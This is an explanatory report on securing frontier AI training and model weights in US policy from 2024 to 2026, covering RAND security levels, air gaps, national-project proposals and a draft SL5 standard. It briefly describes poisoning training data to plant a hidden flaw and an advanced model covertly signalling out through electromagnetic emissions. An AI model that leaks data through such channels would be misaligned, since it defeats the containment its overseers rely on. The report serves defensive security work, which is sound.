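# Secure frontier AI computing in official US policy, 2024–2026: what advocates proposed and what the government adopted

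## What secure frontier compute means and how binding each kind of US document is

Secure frontier compute means data centers that can train or run the most capable AI models of their time (frontier AI) and withstand theft and sabotage by capable states. From 2024 on, several writers and research institutes argued that the United States needed such facilities, and some wanted the government to run the training itself. Between 2024 and 2026, an advisory commission, two presidents and Congress produced documents that touch on the same idea. Whether those documents match what the advocates wanted depends on what "secure" covers in each one and whom each one binds.

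### What a training cluster does and what attackers want from it

A frontier training cluster consists of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, connected closely enough to work on one calculation. A language model starts as billions of random numbers. The chips use these numbers to predict each next fragment of a batch of text, measure the error, and work out which way to adjust each number to reduce it. They exchange these corrections over the cluster's internal network, apply them, and move on to the next batch. This repeats for weeks or months. The software periodically saves all the numbers to disk so that a crash does not wipe out the entire run.

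Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers keep refining a model after the main training run, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this later stage. The weights then go to researchers, the company's internal tools and the servers that answer customers. The basic study of how to guard them, *Securing AI Model Weights* from the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), covers five settings that need protection. Training is one of the five, so securing only the training cluster protects the weights for only part of the time they need it.

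Model weights come first on most lists of things to protect because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone with stolen weights could run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Training methods are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can't run a stolen method right away, and it is of little use without chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A method can also be short enough to explain in a few sentences, and securing a data center doesn't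 stop people from talking about it. Experts at the team's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak in casual conversation at a party.

Developers scrape much of their training text from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can often get the same text without breaking into the developer's systems. A rival who collects enough of a model's answers can also use them as training data for an imitation.

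An attacker may also prefer to sabotage a model instead of stealing it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that a hostile state gains from stopping a rival's progress as well as from copying it. The attacker could tamper with hardware on its way to the building, or plant poisoned text that gives the finished model a hidden flaw. Poisoned text is hard to block through isolation because a training cluster needs outside data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area for screening, but concede that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers.

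### Five levels of security, defined by the attacker

RAND set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and most of the later debate uses them. Each level describes a system that should withstand attacks of a roughly defined size, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these sizes unchanged in their own framework for training methods.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | A measure new at this level |
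|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money and more access) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
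| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

RAND says a system at SL1, SL3 or SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but it makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in its class. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

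RAND meant the levels as a way to calibrate effort and expressly not as a compliance regime, so a company that calls a building "SL5" is naming the attacker it has in mind, and the label involves no RAND inspection. The 2024 levels cover only the theft of weights, leaving out sabotage and training methods. Thiergart and colleagues have since begun to turn SL5 into an engineering standard that covers both, and they released a first draft in March 2026.

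### Air gap, SCIF and classified compute

These three terms describe different things: the absence of a network connection, an approved room, and a computer authorized to hold classified government information. Writers on AI security often use them as if each implied the others.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a post on an internet-security mailing list, discusses an engineering definition under which data may cross only by hand and under human control. Manual transfer is the weak point, because an employee can carry out a drive. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 ways of stealing model weights.

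A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building that the government has accredited for its most sensitive intelligence. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 705, allows agencies to process, store, use or discuss such intelligence only in an accredited SCIF. The head of an intelligence agency, or a delegate, grants the accreditation and can waive the construction standards for a documented mission need. The directive let older facilities follow older rules until their next accreditation. According to the Security Industry Association (SIA, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence ended that exception in January 2025 and gave every SCIF in the country until the end of 2028 to comply.

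A private company can build a facility with the walls, locks and shielding of a SCIF without the facility being a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped training network in buildings that follow parts of ICD 705. The network could join several sites over encrypted links but would have no connection to outside networks. It would be legally unclassified, and the secrets inside would belong to the company. The company's chief security officer would replace the government accreditor, and private vetting would replace security clearances.

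Classified compute means computers accredited to process classified government information. The Defense Department assigns cloud services "impact levels" based on the data they may hold, as set out in the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, its information technology agency. Level 2 is for public information, Level 4 is for controlled but unclassified information, and Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems. Only Level 6 allows classified information, up to Secret, and DoD (2025) kept that rule in its newer guide for cloud providers. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is unrelated to Security Level 5 (SL5), despite the similar abbreviations.

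Classified computers can have many network connections. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret, which runs from three regions more than 500 miles apart, is operated by cleared US citizens, and connects directly to SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. Its operators care which networks it joins but do not want to isolate it from all of them.

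A model also doesn't need to be trained in a classified facility to do classified work. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So the military had been doing classified work with models from a company that trains on commercial computing and sells to the public. A classified server protects what officers type into the model and what comes back, but not the copies of the weights that the company keeps elsewhere. RAND warns that one less secure copy is enough to undo an otherwise comprehensive defense.

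### Three meanings of a secure AI data center

When officials call an AI data center secure, they may mean that it keeps government data away from outsiders. Impact Level 6 and ICD 705 serve this purpose. They protect the secrets of the agency using the data center, even if the model it runs is one that anyone can download for free.

Advocates of SL5 are mostly worried about the theft of a company's model weights, and the thief may well be an employee who is allowed in the building. A cluster could protect the weights very well without holding any classified information. Even a cluster that holds a lot of classified information could offer little protection against this theft if the same weights are also stored on an ordinary server elsewhere.

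"Secure frontier compute" can also mean keeping foreign components and foreign investment out of data centers. This overlaps with preventing theft and sabotage, because a compromised component or a well-placed investor can give an attacker access. RAND calls for companies to vet their investors at SL4 and use only extremely reliable hardware suppliers at SL5. As a standalone policy, excluding foreign parts and money is by far the easiest to check, since officials can read a parts list or a share register. But a data center with approved chips and only American funding can still leave its model weights accessible to thousands of employees.

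### How much force each document has

The official documents range from advice that nobody has to follow to contracts that courts will enforce. They appear below roughly in order from least to most binding.

| Document | Who must obey | Who can undo it | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission recommendation | Nobody | No one needs to; Congress can ignore it | The commission backed the idea | That the government adopted it |
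| Action plan | Nobody, in law | The president, at any time | The White House endorsed the idea | That any agency acted |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president or a successor; Congress by law; the courts | The president told agencies to act | That they did, or had the money |
| Presidential memorandum | The agencies it addresses | The same as for an order | The same as for an order | That the public text is the whole policy |
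| Authorizing law | Agencies, and companies where the law covers them | Congress by a new law; the courts | Congress passed a text that became law | That Congress paid for it |
| Appropriation | Agencies that spend the money | Congress by a new law; unspent money can also expire | Money is legally available | That anyone has spent it |
| Signed lease or contract | The parties who signed | The parties, on its terms; the courts | Two parties committed to specific terms | That the building exists, or that other sites follow the same terms |

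On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan with more than 90 recommended actions, and the president signed three related executive orders. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the plan is not formally binding on agencies or companies, while the orders do bind agencies. Agencies still have reason to follow the plan, because the president can dismiss most agency heads. Executive orders can also be short-lived. One of the three revoked President Biden's order on AI data centers, which Biden had signed about six months earlier.

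Executive orders also often affect private companies only indirectly. A president generally needs authority from Congress to order a company to do something, so executive orders usually attach conditions to things companies want, such as federal land, permits or government contracts. A developer that wants none of these can often continue as before.

Memoranda have much the same legal effect as executive orders, even though the table lists them one row lower. The government publishes executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, but it doesn't have to publish memoranda, and a president can classify all or part of a national security memorandum. If the published text contains no strict rules for protecting model weights, that is only weak evidence that no such rules exist, because they might be in a classified annex.

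A common mistake in reading laws is to assume that a program Congress creates also has funding. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defense policy, and it can use that act to create a program and specify a dollar amount without providing the money. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, which generally comes in a separate law. How binding a provision is also depends on its wording: "shall" creates a duty, "may" gives permission, and a "sense of Congress" states an opinion. Many AI provisions order only a study or a report.

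A signed lease or contract is at the bottom of the table because it is the best evidence of a real commitment, and it generally remains in force after the order that prompted it ends. However, it binds only the parties that signed it and cannot override a law. Government contracts commonly let the agency cancel if it pays the contractor's costs, and the parties often keep the security terms private.

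Seven facts matter about any official text on AI data centers: the role it gives the government, the facilities it covers, the attacker it assumes, whether it requires isolation, its provisions for staff, how binding it is, and what money and deadlines come with it. When these match an earlier proposal, there has been uptake, meaning that the proposal's content has appeared in policy. Uptake alone does not prove influence, since officials worried about the same spies can choose the same protections independently.

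## Proposals for a government-run or government-secured AGI project

Four proposals from 2024 and 2025 are detailed enough to compare with later policy. Three are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI that can do it far better. The fourth applies to any very large training cluster.

The best-known proposal is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo while working there. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones", where developers would get fast permits in exchange for stronger security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the company Gladstone AI, examines how a national project could work, drawing on a year of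 research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), by a Cambridge researcher, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. It was finished in September 2024 and released in July 2025.

| Proposal | Who runs it | Who pays | What it isolates | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
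| *Situational Awareness* | A joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with the government in charge | Congress | All data centers that train or run the models; researchers work in a SCIF | Forecast for late 2026 to 2028, ideally sooner |
| Institute for Progress | Companies, with a federal "czar" coordinating the zones | Companies, with federal help to finance power plants | No air gap; tighter access controls and screening | At once, by a new executive order |
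| Harris and Harris | Companies day to day, under Energy Department supervision | Investors for the models; the government for security, control and oversight | A new, remote site at about SL5 | Construction within months of April 2025 |
| Belfield | The US government, with allies and companies as partners | Allied governments, companies and investors | Clusters on US soil, with US agencies running their security | No date; a pilot comes first |

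### How each project would work

In the chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that frightening demonstrations of AI will lead officials to ask, around 2026 or 2027, whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expects the leading companies to then agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He compares this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the researchers would not necessarily become government employees. He calls his main claim descriptive, but he plainly wants the project too. He argues that if it is coming anyway, the government should start a couple of years early, because security takes that long to build.

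His security list is the strictest of the four. It includes fully air-gapped data centers with fortifications and response teams equal to those of the most secure military bases. Researchers would need clearances, take regular integrity tests, work under constant monitoring and accept limits on their freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep trying to break in.

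Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for the data centers that run finished models. That would rule out selling access to the models over the internet, as companies normally do. He expects civilian products to arrive later, once the most dangerous period is over. Until then the project would have few customers, so his plan depends heavily on Congress appropriating the trillions of dollars he predicts.

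Harris and Harris doubt that Congress would pay for the whole project. Forecasts at the time put the big cloud companies' infrastructure spending at $300 billion in 2025, almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, and a secure project would cost significantly more each year. They would therefore let investors keep funding the models and share the profits from any that the project can sell securely. The government would fund security, research on controlling the models, and oversight, which investors neglect. The Energy Department would supervise the project because it has expertise in supercomputers, security and nuclear nonproliferation. It would not manage the daily work, because most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, thought the government would do that badly.

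Harris and Harris also want a new building. Several teams had looked into upgrading an existing data center to the necessary level of security and preliminarily concluded that it can't be done. Part of the problem is that computers give off electromagnetic signals that an attacker can read from outside, and preventing this requires more distance between the servers and the walls. Staff would need careful vetting but not necessarily government clearances, which take too long. Harris and Harris think the right private firms could do the background checks faster and better.

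The Institute for Progress asks for much less. Each of its zones would hold clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. The institute estimated that building a data center costs about $11,250 per chip for each year of use, and that electricity costs only about 5% of that. Developers can easily afford the power but can't get it soon enough, so they might accept security rules in return for permits that save them years.

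In return, companies would have to meet existing federal standards, such as the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The institute concedes that these standards do not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, so it wants intelligence agencies to help screen staff, track equipment shipments and stage test attacks. The Institute for Progress (2025) also proposed the zones in its comments to the government on the planned AI Action Plan. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta, who co-wrote the institute's plan, set a goal of secure 5-gigawatt clusters within three to five years.

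Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, which the United States led and allies helped fund, getting access according to their contribution. Belfield admits that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. In the AI version, the United States would make the decisions, and the other members could object or withdraw. A pilot project would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, the members would build bigger clusters and eventually merge the remaining private and national projects into theirs. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build, which is far too slow if Aschenbrenner's forecast is right.

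### The argument behind the proposals

The proposals differ a lot in ambition, but they rest on roughly the same chain of reasoning:

1. Frontier AI will decide the balance of power between states.
2. Rival states will therefore try to steal or sabotage it.
3. Companies can't or won't pay for enough protection.
4. So the state must provide it.

Aschenbrenner holds the strongest version of the opening premise. He expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of only months could decide a war. Some of the best-known critics of a national project agree with him about the stakes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI chief Alexandr Wang warned that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire (Fortune, 2025). One reason they give is that other states could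 not ignore an attempt to monopolize something as powerful as superintelligence.

Harris and Harris themselves acknowledge a more awkward objection. Superintelligence gives its builder power only if the builder can control it, and there are reasons to believe nobody can. If nobody can, the winner of the race gains nothing, and perfect security would only keep the danger in American hands for a while. They want better intelligence on Chinese progress partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence at all.

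Belfield's case also depends on the technical assumption that better models will keep requiring much more computing. If new methods greatly reduced the computing needed for frontier training, or let developers spread it over many small sites, there would be no obvious place to guard.

The Institute for Progress's proposal depends on only a mild version of the premise. The Institute points out that the military will get much of its AI from private companies, citing OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. An official who thinks superintelligence is decades away could accept that and still support the zones, but would have little reason to support Aschenbrenner's project.

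### How much there is to steal

There is good evidence that rivals try to steal AI technology. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, a Chinese group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, and state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to sensitive cloud data. They also make the larger claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, but they rely mostly on unnamed sources for it. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who makes a similar claim but presents it as an assumption.

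How much a spy would gain is harder to judge. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China. He worried more about the theft of training methods, because he expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept them secret. By April 2025 Harris and Harris were describing Chinese labs as genuine contenders even without espionage. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which matched OpenAI's best available model on many benchmarks. If rivals can get that close without stealing, better security protects a smaller lead than Aschenbrenner assumed.

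He would probably still want it. He argues in his essay that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months means racing with no margin. Even a slightly longer lead could therefore be valuable if the leader spends the extra time on safety.

### Whether companies can protect themselves

The argument that companies *won't* pay is based on competition, since a developer that spends heavily on security slows down and its competitors overtake it. The Institute for Progress calls this a market failure, because the company bears the whole cost of the protection while the public bears much of the harm from a theft. Using rough numbers, Aschenbrenner argues that security that slows every lab by 10% still leaves the country with 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, whereas instant theft leaves it with none. This exaggerates the contrast,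 since some secrets would survive weak security and some would leak through strong security. But the incentive problem is real even if the true figures are much closer.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It concluded that AI labs face state threats that no single company can handle, and recommended public funding for protections that a company can't justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

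The argument that companies *can't* protect themselves is that only governments have some of the necessary powers and knowledge. A company can't imprison an employee for leaking. Belfield notes that a US employer generally can't turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it, and that a company acting alone would struggle to recruit people to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. According to Harris and Harris, even the standards for blocking electromagnetic leaks are classified. Aschenbrenner also cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the risk to single-digit percentages would take more or less a government project.

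However, Aschenbrenner's own essay contains evidence against his position. He admires the secrecy of trading firms, which protect their secrets without state help even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's entire advantage. He also mentions that hackers stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Several Soviet spies worked on the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom Belfield considers perhaps the most important of them. The SL5 draft standard gives a company's own security chief the role of the government accreditor, which suggests that at least some specialists think a private facility could get close to the top security level.

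Government involvement can also create new openings for attackers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that combining private frontier AI with the nuclear weapons laboratories moves sensitive data across more organizations, some less secure than others. The weapons systems stay on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research does not.

### How much the state would have to do

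Even if companies spend too little on security, it doesn't follow that the government should run the training. The usual remedies would be to subsidize the protection, require it, or reward companies that provide it, and the Institute for Progress doesn't go beyond these. NSA staff could test a company's defenses and soldiers could guard its gates without having any say over what the company trains.

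Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary, but his case for putting the government in charge depends much more on his views about who should control superintelligence. He thinks it will be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that a chief executive should not control it, just as one should not own a nuclear arsenal. A reader who rejects that comparison can accept everything he says about Chinese spies and still support something like the compute zones instead of a government-run project.

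Harris and Harris also want the state involved because sabotage can make theft easier. In November 2024 they visited a data center, which they valued at about $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator described how to destroy a key component for under $20,000, and the center's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. If an attacker disabled the most secure data center in the country, its owner would have to fall behind or move the work somewhere less secure, where the weights would be easier to steal. Private guards and locks can't deter such attacks on their own, and Harris and Harris want any attack to be traceable so that the government can credibly threaten to retaliate.

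### Provoking rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, starting with covert cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centers. They expect this to work because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and the $20,000 attack is a strong example.

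Keeping the project secret to avoid this would be hard. Everyone who discussed the matter with Harris and Harris agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to hide. Spreading the cluster over several states would not help, because intelligence specialists considered the links between sites too vulnerable.

Harris and Harris reply that private development is just as provocative. They argue that a company close to building a superweapon will draw a response whether or not the government owns it, and that for now the company would have much weaker defenses. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks leaving AI to private companies is safe. It is less convincing as a defense of their own plan, which would combine the data center with offensive operations to delay China's progress, including hacking Chinese data centers. A private company training a model may alarm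 Beijing, but it doesn't carry out such operations for the US government.

Schmidt's views are hard to classify. He founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank. Before Trump took office in January 2025, SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* urged the incoming administration to organize AGI "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out about two months later. The two texts might be compatible, since a government could fund ambitious research without trying to monopolize the results, but officials who followed both would have received conflicting advice about the Manhattan Project as a model.

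Belfield proposes bringing in allies to reduce the risk of provocation. A surprise attack would be hard to plan if several governments and companies had to agree to it. A joint project would also need to tell its members when training runs happen and what the tests find, and it could share some of this information with China. That might help, but Beijing could see a coalition of every major chip-producing democracy as a bigger threat than the United States alone. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar coalition, along with an offer to let other countries, including non-democracies, share the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

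### Concentrating power

Many people who worry about a state project fear what their own government would do with the result more than they fear China's reaction. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, and puts the national project first for security but last for peacefulness and resistance to misuse, even though Belfield wants heavy government involvement. The allied project comes first on five criteria, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, not measurements.

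Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse, because an executive with a private superintelligence could overthrow the government, and AI companies have shown little ability to restrain their own leaders. He adds that governments already have the weapons to kill or rule their citizens, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept this power in check for centuries. The government hid the Manhattan Project from Congress and even from the vice president, and he suggests improving on this by having the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

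Harris and Harris have much less faith in these institutions. They think the existing checks on power "simply fall apart" once someone controls a superintelligence, and that a political appointee with a four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history. They would protect whistleblowers, let overseers talk directly to researchers so that project leaders can't filter the information, and require several people to approve major decisions. These safeguards would have to be in place before the project needed them.

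Project security requires a small group, closed rooms and strict limits on what each person knows, but these conditions also make abuse harder to notice and report. None of the advocates fully resolves this conflict. Harris and Harris acknowledge it and leave much of the design as a list of open questions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a scenario to prepare for and proposes seven safety features to reduce its risks. Belfield adds that secrecy can lead a government into mistakes even when nobody abuses it, as in the 1950s, when American officials wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles.

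### The advocates' case by 2026

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach judges that by May 21, 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay had come true, found support or stayed on track. The political forecasts had done much worse. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the US government had even loosened its export controls. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Aschenbrenner was running an AI-focused hedge fund, which gives him a financial stake in the boom he predicted.

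For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank possible measures by importance. A government-run training project does not appear in the top ten. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, and joint investment by government and companies ranked sixth. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a different kind of deterrence, which relies on data centers remaining vulnerable to sabotage. The two can coexist to some extent, because a copy of the weights is easier to protect than the building where the training happens. But a government that made its data centers very hard to attack would weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect to hold every country back.

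## Proposed engineering standards for protecting AI training from state attackers

Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris, and the other advocates describe the attacker they want to keep out but leave most of the engineering to others. Much of that work comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and the draft SL5 standard, written by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025.

### How RAND built its levels

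RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The rest were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

The team first defined the five kinds of attacker, then listed ways to reach the weights. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that aren't public. The list has 38 methods in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribery, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, armed break-ins and a military takeover of the building.

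The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker, estimating roughly how likely a single operation using that method would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally placed the defense against a method at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for every attacker up to crime syndicates but higher for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defense against those methods.

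The scores are less precise than they look, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and RAND settled on a rough center of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, where most of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The list may therefore be missing some of the attacks that SL5 is supposed to stop, and RAND assumes that states have methods it doesn't know about.

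### What RAND thought SL5 would take

RAND expected training and any research that needs direct access to the weights to happen on a completely isolated network. Armed guards would protect it, nobody would work on it alone, and staff would inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. The AI company would maintain eight layers of defense, each designed to hold even if all the others failed.

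A model on an isolated network can't serve customers over the internet. To make this possible securely, RAND proposed a sealed, tamper-proof device that would hold the weights, run the model and send out answers, but have no way to output the weights. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites guard their most important cryptographic keys in a similar way. RAND knew of no such device for AI models, which is one reason it considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Two years later, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked designing and building such a device as the eighth most important task in AI security.

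Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach from model weights to training methods and found 44 ways to steal them. Their main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At the two highest security levels, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. They expect security to hurt productivity more for training methods than for weights, because a company can lock weights in a room but its researchers have to talk to each other.

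### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. The first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds to a widely used catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The acknowledgments name security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, who don't necessarily endorse the contents.

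The draft assumes RAND's SL5 attacker, whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge and who can use access that a state has built up over decades. It is meant mainly for an AI company that has almost automated its own research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage, a frontier model increasingly creates value by doing research inside the company instead of answering customers.

This assumption matters because an air gap would ruin a company that depends on selling access to its best model over the internet, while a company that mainly uses the model internally could accept one. If customers remain the main source of income, few companies are likely to adopt an air gap voluntarily.

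The company would decide which models need SL5 protection and put them, along with the research behind them, on an air-gapped network. Smaller isolated networks inside it, called weight enclaves, would hold the weights. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings, would happen in an enclave. Enclaves would run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers couldn't write and try out code there. Experiments that an AI model designs would run on confined machines in the outer network, where untested code can't reach the weights directly.

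Each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility, and enclaves at different sites couldn't connect directly. Each outer-network link between sites would pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic.

### A worked example of the bandwidth limit

Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap how fast data can leave. Model weights are very large and most useful outputs are small, so a low enough cap lets the outputs through but makes copying the weights impractically slow. The cap still works if an attacker has taken over the software undetected.

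Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number. They leave the threshold as an open question, because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the company expects. For illustration, suppose the weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, and the cap is 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

The same cap would let through about 125,000 characters of plain text every second, far more than a research team could read. RAND gives two example limits, both stricter than 1 megabit per second for a model of this size.

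| Limit on outgoing data | Data that can leave in a month | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 33 terabytes | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 330 gigabytes | 93 days |
| RAND's SL5 limit for an isolated network | 50 gigabytes | 20 months |
| RAND's SL4 example: 5% of the weights' size per year | About 4 gigabytes | 20 years |

The SL4 example is the strictest here because its limit scales with the model's size, while the SL5 limit is fixed. For models above 12 terabytes, the SL5 limit is stricter. The SL4 limit applies to continuous connections such as network cables, while the SL5 limit also counts drives and paper. An SL5 system would have to meet both limits because the levels are cumulative.

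A bandwidth cap has limits as a defense. A thief who compresses the weights to half their size needs only half the time. Even 93 days is not very long for an attacker who can work for years, so a cap of 1 megabit per second would protect the model only if someone noticed the theft or the model became outdated before the transfer finished. The cap would do almost nothing to protect training methods, because a 100-kilobyte description of a new method would get out in less than a second.

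A bandwidth limit also suits an internal model much better than a public one. A company that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day needs a connection of at least 93 megabits per second, and a thief who took over that whole connection could copy the weights in a day. Someone would notice, because every customer would be cut off, but the thief could instead use a smaller share of the connection over a longer period. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and nearly free, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

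### Buildings, chips, staff and suppliers

All equipment on the SL5 network would be in rooms that follow parts of ICD 705, the government's standard for SCIFs. Which parts apply would depend on whether the company worries only about stolen weights or also about sabotage and stolen methods. The rooms would have soundproof walls, normally no windows, and two interlocking doors at each entrance so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be banned. Servers that handle the weights would also sit in shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power, partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send out messages by varying its computer's emissions.

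The chips are harder to protect. In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose processor called the host manages the AI chips, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the chips' memory. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each chip lock the host out of its memory before decrypting incoming data, then encrypt the results before letting the host back in. The chips would also encrypt traffic between them, and each would use a secret key installed at the factory to prove that it is genuine and running approved software.

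According to the draft, the commercial chips of early 2026 didn't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the host's processor for part of this protection, and the makers of commercial chips did not promise security against someone with physical access. An attacker might also leak data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. Chipmakers have to build such protections into the design, so buyers need to ask for them years in advance.

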